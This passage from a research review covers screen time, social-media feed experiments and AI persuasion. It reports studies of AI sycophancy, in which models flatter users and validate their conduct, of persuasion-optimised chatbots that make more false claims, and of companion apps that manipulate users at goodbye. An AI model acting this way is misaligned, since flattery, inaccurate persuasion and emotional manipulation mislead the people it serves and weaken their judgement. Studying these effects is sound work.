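Only 119 of the 467 people kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. The main analysis kept everyone in their original group whether or not they complied, which avoids comparing disciplined people with undisciplined ones. Average screen time in the first group still fell from 314 to 161 minutes a day. But the attention result covers only the 244 people with valid scores on all three tests, and those who stayed in the study had better attention at the start than those who dropped out. Most participants (83%)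 were keen to use their phones less. Participants also knew the study was about smartphones and well-being, so some may have tried harder on the test when they expected to do better.

The treatment was also too broad to show what interface design does, because the app blocked maps, email and web browsing along with feeds. When tested, sleep, self-control, social connection and changes in how people spent their time did not explain the gain in attention. Still, if two weeks of blocking are enough to improve people's concentration, constant access probably distracts them more than it permanently damages their ability to concentrate. Someone could also do well on the attention test and still accept a weak argument about pensions.

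### Short videos and the direction of cause

Much of the public alarm about attention concerns short videos. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) combined 71 studies with a total of 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to have poorer attention (r = −0.38) and poorer inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse (r = −0.41). The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. An r of −0.38 means people whose use is one standard deviation above average tend to score 0.38 standard deviations below average on attention.

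The evidence on cognition is weaker than the total of 98,299 suggests. Brown (2025), in *Study*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, points out that this part of the analysis used only 14 studies, all from China. Cognition had a weak negative relationship with the time people spent watching (−0.20) and stronger ones with addiction (−0.37) and emotional attachment to the apps (−0.55). The analysis found no link with reasoning, which is closer to deliberation than attention is.

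A correlation alone does not show what causes what. Short videos may weaken attention, easily distracted people may prefer short videos, or stress may lead to both. Brown finds it plausible that people with poor self-control become compulsive viewers, and argues that if the videos caused the harm, viewing time should matter more. The argument is reasonable, but people often misremember how long they watched, which would weaken the measured correlation even if the videos were harmful. Addiction questionnaires also tend to include questions about loss of control, so some of their correlation with poor inhibitory control comes from the questions themselves.

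An experiment can establish the direction of cause and effect by randomly assigning who watches short videos. Few researchers have run one, and Nguyen and colleagues classed 87% of the studies in their review as correlational. They cite work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who found that heavier users had poorer sustained attention in a comparison at one point in time. In a long-term experiment, however, sustained attention did not change significantly after people used short videos.

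A more recent experiment, *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, tested prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home. People who had just watched short videos did worse than a control group, but a follow-up study found no significant difference when participants had only one cue to watch for. The researchers think part of people's attention stays on the last video. This effect would be short-lived, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one that lasts for weeks.

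*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers a wider range of devices and habits. It describes small but consistent links between digital technology use and everyday lapses of attention, and some evidence that reducing multitasking improves attention in the short term.

### The phone on the desk

Some psychologists claim that a phone reduces attention even when nobody touches it. In 2017, Adrian Ward and colleagues reported that people did worse on tests of working memory and reasoning when their phones were nearby. They suggested that resisting the phone takes mental effort.

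Pileggi, Manara and colleagues write that most attempts to repeat the result found no effect. PsyPost describes a meta-analysis by Hartanto and colleagues that found no significant effect, even among people who depended heavily on their phones. Castelo and colleagues cite other meta-analyses that found a small effect.

The evidence on interruptions is more consistent. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of just 2.8 seconds led people to make more errors in a task with a fixed sequence of steps. A buzzing phone is therefore more likely to disrupt concentration than a silent one, and companies control many of the notifications that make phones buzz.

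### What people learn from social media

Better concentration does not necessarily make people better informed. When Castelo's participants lost mobile internet, they spent less time on a group of activities that included reading the news and watching television and YouTube.

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They report in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) that these users then knew less about the news than the control group. The users' views on policy became less polarised, but they did not feel significantly less hostile towards the other party.

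A larger team ran a similar experiment with Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election, this time for six weeks. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge. Further analysis suggested that people knew less about general news but may also have believed fewer false stories, and such opposite changes can cancel out in an index. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced support for Donald Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues note that this effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

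The loss of news knowledge is a problem for the critics' argument. Whatever Facebook did to people's concentration, they had been learning news there that they did not pick up elsewhere after leaving. People who leave permanently might lose less knowledge, because they have more reason to find a new source.

The "News Finds Me" perception, the belief that there is no need to look for news because it will arrive anyway, could explain why they did not look elsewhere. Homero Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2017, surveyed the same Americans twice. Those who held this belief more strongly later used traditional news less and knew less about politics. Surveying people twice helps to establish whether the belief came first, but people with little interest in politics may be more likely both to hold it and to forget the news they see.

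Scharfbillig and colleagues warn that such users see only one facet of reality. Which facet they see depends partly on how the feed ranks posts. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in people's chronological feeds but only 11.3% in their algorithmic ones. People who wait for news to reach them would therefore get less of it from journalists in the algorithmic feed. Researchers could test whether feeds also give people false confidence by asking participants in a deactivation study how informed they feel and comparing the answers with what they know.

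### Three experiments on feeds and political attitudes

Deactivation studies cut participants off from the friends, news and advertising on a service as well as from its ranking of posts. Other experiments keep people on the service and change only what the feed shows them.

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. They reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), a well-known paper in this field. Users with the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

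*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a paper that *Science* published in 2025, reports an experiment that changed only how much hostile political content people saw in their X feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension. For a week, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to other participants' feeds.

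Participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues describe each change as comparable in size to at least three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, and the 2.1-degree difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few can have tailored their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

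The preprint found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. If hiding hostile posts does reduce engagement, the reduction is probably small.

In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds over seven weeks in a study of 4,965 Americans. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The table shows each effect in percentage points, compared with people who did not switch.

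| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

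### Why the results differ

People's starting points explain much of the apparent conflict. Most users in the Meta study were already used to a ranked feed, as were the X users who turned the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues found that turning it on led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If ranking changes whom people follow, removing it later will not undo the change, so a study that only removes it will find no effect.

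This explanation is uncertain. X users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average than the rest. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who change a default may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how much they value control.

The experiments also changed the feeds in different ways. A chronological feed alters many things at once, and some of the changes may offset each other. In the Meta study, for example, it reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased posts from untrustworthy sources. Piccardi's extension targeted only hostile posts, and in the group that saw fewer of them, it cut exposure by 91%. Milli and colleagues had found that political posts in Twitter's ranked feed were more hostile than those in the chronological feed, but switching to the ranked feed changes exposure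 to hostile posts much less than the extension did.

The studies also measured different attitudes. The University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deep political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. Piccardi's participants came to feel differently about their opponents within a week, but they answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. Their anger and sadness changed while scrolling, but those effects were no longer detectable in the final survey, and the warmer feelings might have faded later too.

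Finally, each result comes from one platform at one time. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues point out that Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, so the control group in the Meta study did not see the usual feed. The X result depends on an algorithm that promoted conservative posts in 2023, and the people who changed their views were mostly Republicans and independents.

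None of these experiments shows how people reached their new opinions. The X users who became more conservative may have absorbed the mood of popular accounts, or they may have read arguments and found them convincing. Only the first explanation would support the critics' claim about deliberation. According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions based on cues should change more easily than those based on arguments, so researchers could distinguish between the explanations by presenting the users with good counterarguments a month later.

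### What experiments on individuals miss

All these studies compare people who live in the same society. Suppose a newspaper's editors notice that angry headlines spread further on Facebook, and start writing all their headlines that way. People who have deactivated Facebook will read the same headlines as people who still use it. The change affects both groups equally, so comparing them shows no effect.

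There is some evidence that politicians adapt like this. According to internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, European political parties told the company that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards more negative messages. Voters without a Facebook account would have heard many of those messages too. Common ground is also something a whole population shares, so changing a few thousand people's feeds can hardly cause or reverse the loss of it that worries Scharfbillig and colleagues.

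Experiments on individuals can also exaggerate the harm of leaving Facebook. A person who leaves while her friends stay misses the news they share there. If they all left together, they might share it somewhere else, and the loss of knowledge could be smaller.

Effects that build up over years are just as hard to detect. Suppose a feed weakens some ability by 0.01 standard deviations a month. If the monthly effects add up, the loss after ten years is 1.2 standard deviations, a very large effect. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the loss never exceeds 0.02. A two-month experiment would almost certainly fail to distinguish these cases, because the loss by then is at most 0.02 in both.

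*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by the economists Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, studies whole societies by comparing places that gained 3G mobile internet at different times. It found that confidence in government fell as coverage spread, where governments did not censor the internet. Unlike an experiment on individuals, this comparison includes how local politicians and publishers responded. But it cannot separate the effects of feed design from those of internet access in general. The study also found that 3G helped to expose real corruption, so some citizens may have lost confidence because they were better informed.

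## Personalised persuasion by AI

A feed selects from posts that people have already written. Generative AI can also write a new message for each reader and answer their objections, which critics expect to be a much stronger form of influence. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people, but much less evidence that its strength comes from personal data about the reader, as critics often assume.

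### Nudges that keep changing

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) gives that name to choice architecture that software continually updates from data about the individual. An ordinary nudge, such as a default setting, stays the same until someone redesigns it. Yeung compares a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which suggests a route to each driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and the traffic.

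Suppose a campaign wants the woman on the bus to oppose a pension tax. Its software could run through a loop:

1. **Observe.** It records that she reads posts about retired people and usually opens the app at ten past eight.
2. **Predict.** From the behaviour of similar people, it estimates which message is most likely to move her.
3. **Adapt.** It shows her a message about what the tax would cost a retired couple.
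4. **Measure.** It records whether she reads to the end, replies or shares.
5. **Repeat.** It updates its estimates for her and for people like her, then chooses the next message.

An A/B test finds the version that works best on average, whereas this loop can choose a different version for each person.

A political campaign can personalise the topic a voter sees (pensions or immigration), the wording of the message (the cost to a couple or to the economy) and its timing (when she is on the bus or on a quiet Sunday). Recommender systems have long personalised what people see. Fogg's concepts of "tailoring" and "suggestion" cover wording and timing respectively. Most experiments with AI have tested only the wording.

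Yeung argues that hypernudges are extremely powerful, partly because one company can apply them to millions of people at once. Her argument is theoretical, and she does not measure their effect. Personal data makes persuasion more effective only if people respond differently to the same message and the software can predict how. Suppose half of voters move 4 points after a message about families and 2 points after one about the economy, while the other half do the reverse. Sending everyone the same message moves opinion by 3 points on average. Choosing each voter's message with perfect predictions would raise this to 4 points, but predictions that are right 60% of the time would raise it only to 3.2.

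### Matching messages to personality

In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues published a well-known test of psychological targeting, which matches messages to people's personalities. They aimed Facebook advertisements at users whose "likes" suggested particular traits, for example by writing one beauty advertisement for extraverts and another for introverts. People clicked and bought more when the advertisement matched their presumed personality.

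Dean Eckles and other critics objected that Facebook had not shown the advertisements to random groups. Its delivery system directs each advertisement to the users most likely to respond, so the people who saw a matching version may have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. That difference could explain some of the extra purchases.

At that time, someone still had to write every version, but language models have since removed most of that work. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe a possible "manipulation machine" that infers people's personalities from what they read and adapts political advertisements without human help. In their studies, advertisements matched to personality were more effective.

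The effects in this research are usually small. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, participants said how much of $100 they would give to a politician who used an AI-written message. A participant who was one standard deviation more liberal offered about $2 more to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

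However, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that tailoring political messages to people's demographic characteristics did not make them more persuasive. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) does not treat this result as conclusive, because the study tested only one model and one way of instructing it. The model may have predicted people's opinions poorly. The original study cites an evaluation of nine models on 22 American demographic groups, in which no model accurately represented the groups' political opinions.

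### A debate with someone who knows your age

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examines live debates rather than single messages. The 900 participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each then spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another participant or the language model GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's personal details.

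Participants whose opponent was GPT-4 with access to their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who faced a human without the data. The odds were 21.9% higher for GPT-4 without the data and 15.7% lower for humans with it, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it reflects both the use of personal data and the difference between a machine and a human. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites it as the effect of personalisation. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates that effect and gives an increase of about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

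The original paper reported that increase as statistically significant. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. Personal data may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive, but the experiment was too small to show whether it did.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

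*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study published in *Science*, separated the possible causes. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

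Some models received post-training, which is further training after the initial training on a large body of text. The most successful method used a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The researchers also gave some chatbots information about the user, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In some conditions they added the user's age, gender, political party and other details. They also trained a reward model to use all this information. The table compares the gains in persuasion.

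| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the user | +0.43 | – |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 | Rose with size among models with the same post-training |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | +2.29 | Fell from 78% to 62% in the newer GPT-4o, compared with other instructions |
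| Reward model, added to open-source models | +2.32 | Fell by 2 percentage points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one | +3.50 | Fell by 13 percentage points |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. The reward model resembles Yeung's loop, since it learns from people's reactions and adapts the next message. But it mostly learned about people in general, and adding details about the individual made little difference.

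Even a chatbot with no personal data could respond to what someone typed. The 0.43 points therefore measure what personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the user. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same models. Some of that advantage may come from answering people's own objections, and some from giving them more information.

The number of factual claims was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. The claims were mostly accurate, but the most persuasive chatbots tended to make more false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points. In those conditions, chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and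 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the study.

False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots that are pushed to supply many facts may run out of true ones and start to give false ones.

### Chatbots that campaign for candidates

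People often have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about individual policies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of the candidates. Before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

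Smithsonian Magazine reports larger shifts, of about ten points, in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to Scientific American, about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part, and the models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to personalise their arguments and others not to use facts. In Poland, neither restriction made a significant difference to which candidate people said they would vote for, though personalisation did help the chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski make his existing supporters more likely to vote. In Canada, conversations with the chatbot supporting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. Removing facts did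 not significantly weaken the chatbot supporting his rival, Mark Carney, so facts may matter more for some candidates than for others.

### Expert opponents and real signatures

Newer studies have compared AI with skilled persuaders and recorded people's behaviour as well as their stated views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, for eight hours on average. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

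The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received further coaching disappeared. This may also help explain why GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly beat humans in Salvi's debates, where the researchers had told it to write only one or two sentences at a time.

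The limit changed the speed, length and content of the replies together, so the effect can't be attributed to the number of claims alone. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also gives reason for caution. In its two experiments with 19,145 people, AI was more persuasive than campaign advertisements. But in the first experiment, telling models to use information did not make them more persuasive overall, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who supported its position from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

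Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition with their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the second, a strategy based on facts about the issue changed attitudes most but produced the smallest rise in signatures, 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine techniques, such as helping people plan what to do or asking for small commitments first, produced a rise of 23.7 points.

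The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signatures mainly among those who did. A campaign could therefore gain many signatures while changing few people's attitudes.

In the study with the debaters, people could also give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. All these signatures and donations were real, but the researchers had paid people to have the conversations, and without payment many of them might have closed the chat after one message.

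### Careful thought or another shortcut?

The persuasion in these results resembles systematic processing, which fits poorly with critics' claim that technology persuades by making people judge quickly from simple cues. The chatbots that beat the debaters supplied a great deal of evidence, in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. When the researchers limited how much the AI could write, people rated its arguments as weaker and felt that they had learned less.

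Critics can reply that a large number of claims is itself a cue, because people can apply a heuristic of the kind Chaiken described, "anyone with so many facts must be right", without understanding the facts. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, which leaves no time to check them. In the debaters' study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

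Petty and Cacioppo found support for such a cue in 1984, using another version of their examination proposal. Students the examination would not affect found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. The quality of the arguments mattered more for students it would affect.

But an inaccurate claim can still be a strong argument. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells the woman on the bus that the tax would cost her parents £900 a year. She may reason carefully from that figure and still reach the wrong conclusion. Reasoning more carefully from it would not correct her mistake, because she could not check the figure.

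Another possible explanation for why making many claims is persuasive is that at least one of them is likely to matter to the listener. This would also explain why personal data adds so little, since the chatbot has less need to predict which claim that is. If each claim has a 5% chance of persuading her, 12 claims give a 46% chance that at least one does, and 37 claims give an 85% chance. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data do not show whether this explanation is right or whether people simply count arguments.

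People may also trust a chatbot because they think machines are objective, as a referee suggested in the peer-review file for Lin's study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). That cannot be the whole explanation, because limiting the AI's replies removed its advantage over the coached debaters.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions based on careful thought last longer, so how long the effects last is another test of the two accounts. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 people again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If AI had relied more on shortcuts than humans did, its effect should have faded faster, but it did not. However, the remaining effects are so small and uncertain that this is weak evidence for the account based on careful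 thought.

A better test would repeat the 1984 design with chatbots, varying the number and strength of the arguments separately, on issues that do and do not affect the participants. If many weak arguments persuaded people as well as many strong ones, that would support the shortcut account. If only strong arguments worked, slowing people down would offer little protection, because they would already be thinking carefully, but about arguments that someone else had selected.

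### Long exposure, moods and rival chatbots

Most of these experiments involve one conversation or a few. Because the effects fade, influence outside a study may depend on how often people talk to a chatbot. Daily conversations might keep renewing the effect, or people might become bored or suspicious. Participants in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, but everyday chatbot users might not expect this. Political campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for text conversations with voters. A campaign could help measure the effect by randomly choosing which voters receive the messages and then comparing turnout between the two groups.

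None of these experiments tested whether a system can exploit passing moods. The personal data described people's characteristics and opinions before the conversation began. No chatbot used a separate measure of whether someone was tired, lonely or angry, and no experiment varied when the message arrived. Continuous updating and good timing are central to a hypernudge, so the gain of 0.43 points is a poor guide to how well one would work. Researchers could test timing by sending the same message at a random moment or when software predicts a person is most receptive.

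The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader at a time. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters hear many competing messages. If equally persuasive chatbots argued for opposite sides, their effects might cancel out and leave voters better informed, or voters might give up trying to decide which claims to believe. Even if the chatbots were equally persuasive, the companies that supply them could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

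## AI assistants as the interface between people and information

An AI assistant's design can affect how people form their beliefs even when nobody has instructed it to persuade them. In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds, but most people who open an assistant just want an answer or some advice.

Suppose the woman on the bus wonders whether the claim about pensions is true. A search engine would give her a page of links, and she would choose between a newspaper, a government website and a forum. A chat assistant selects and compares the sources for her, then gives her one paragraph.

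Many people also bring personal questions to assistants. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had "serious conversations" with AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

### From a list of sources to one answer

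An assistant's answer works like a default because accepting it takes no effort, while checking it means opening and comparing several sources. Sources listed under the answer may get as little attention as a "reject" button on the second page of a cookie pop-up.

The company also controls more through an assistant than through a search engine. A search ranking affects which source the woman reads first, but an assistant also determines which points she sees from each source and how they are worded. If economists disagree about the tax, the paragraph may leave that out, and nothing on the screen will show the omission. In return, she gets an explanation at her level and can ask about anything she doesn't understand.

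Some assistants also remember their users. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, argue that memory, warmth and continuity between conversations together invite people to treat the software as someone who cares about them. Their argument is conceptual, and experiments suggest warmth matters less than it implies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, concludes that people's willingness to take advice depends more on how competent an assistant seems than on whether it seems to have feelings. Cheng and colleagues tested a warm, human-like style against a neutral, machine-like one and found no significant difference in how much the advice affected people's judgements, so a neutral assistant may influence people as much as a warm one.

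### Fluent language as a cue

Psychologists call the ease with which people take something in "fluency". People tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth, even when it comes from something irrelevant, and they treat confidence similarly. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) cites a mock trial in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible. In a later experiment, people trusted a confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, but with experience they began to discount unjustified confidence.

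Both cues are more useful when a person wrote the text. Someone who writes clearly and confidently about pension law has usually studied it. A language model can write equally clear sentences about a real law and an invented one, so clarity is weaker evidence that the content is true. Likes become less informative in the same way when some accounts buy them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further, arguing that plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. They call the resulting feeling of knowing, which Scharfbillig and colleagues also warn about, "Epistemia". On this account, the problem grows as models become more convincing and remains even if every answer is correct.

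The paper offers no data on users, so this is a hypothesis about them. The paper supports it partly with disputed claims about language models, such as that they cannot reason about causes, but the hypothesis doesn't need those claims. People have long trusted encyclopaedias, which have no beliefs either. The hypothesis depends on whether people evaluate a claim less when it comes from an assistant than when it comes from an encyclopaedia or a well-informed friend.

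Researchers could test this thesis by giving one group a single answer and another group separate sources, with the same information and the same hidden contradiction in both. If the thesis is right, the first group should notice the contradiction less often. Counting wrong answers cannot test it, because the thesis also covers correct answers.

### When people follow wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied what people do when an AI assistant is wrong. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces a person's own intuition and deliberation. It distinguishes this from "cognitive offloading", where someone hands a specific task to a tool, such as a calculator, and stays in charge of the result.

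In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example of this type of problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

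People consulted the assistant on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In a later experiment with 450 people, some were offered money for correct answers and told after each problem whether they had got it right. The table shows the percentage of problems that people solved, including those on which they ignored the assistant.

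| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant correct | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Later experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people's accuracy rose 25 points when the assistant was correct and fell 14 when it was wrong. At those rates, an assistant that was right 36% of the time would leave people as accurate as they were without it. This one was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the problems, slightly more than those without it.

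Their confidence rose from 65 to 77 on a 0–100 scale, more than their accuracy did. It did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In the later experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

Payment and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. But people who received both still did much worse when the assistant was wrong than when they had no assistant. That comparison is rough, because each person in the later experiment solved only one problem without the assistant.

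In another experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. They solved fewer problems, but followed wrong advice about as often as people without a time limit (72.3% and 74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all their data, they found some increase in surrender under time pressure. But most people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its advice even without a time limit, so hurry cannot be the main reason they did so.

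Shaw and Nave classify as surrender 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted an assistant that gave a wrong answer. This probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. People often reach the same wrong answers by themselves, so some participants may have done so and taken the assistant's reply as confirmation. The 14-point loss compared with people who had no assistant is a more cautious measure of the harm.

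Following an assistant that is usually right can also be sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tried to rule out this explanation in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) by choosing questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

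In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. People declined more often when a wrong answer cost them money, but those with AI still did so only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a summary does at the top of a search page.

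Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little reason to expect that the researchers had picked questions the AI would get wrong. Newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, so people used to such models could reasonably expect correct answers. The experiments are stronger evidence that having an answer available changes what people do when they don't know something. This matters for citizens because "I don't know" is often the most accurate thing the woman on the bus could say about a pension bill.

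### Assistants that agree with their users

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with, flatter or validate their users too much. Cheng and colleagues found that, on average, 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum's community had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

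The team then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. After eight rounds of messages, those with the approving version rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a related experiment, telling people that an AI had written the advice made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

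People also preferred the version that agreed with them. They trusted its competence 6% to 8% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Many described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", although an adviser's agreement is useful evidence only if the adviser would have disagreed with a weaker case. The effects on judgement were stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective.

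The study had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. An assistant that flatters people about their quarrels may also flatter them about their politics, but the experiments dealt with personal conflicts, so this would need to be tested separately.

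### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters to talk to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said that it was leaving.

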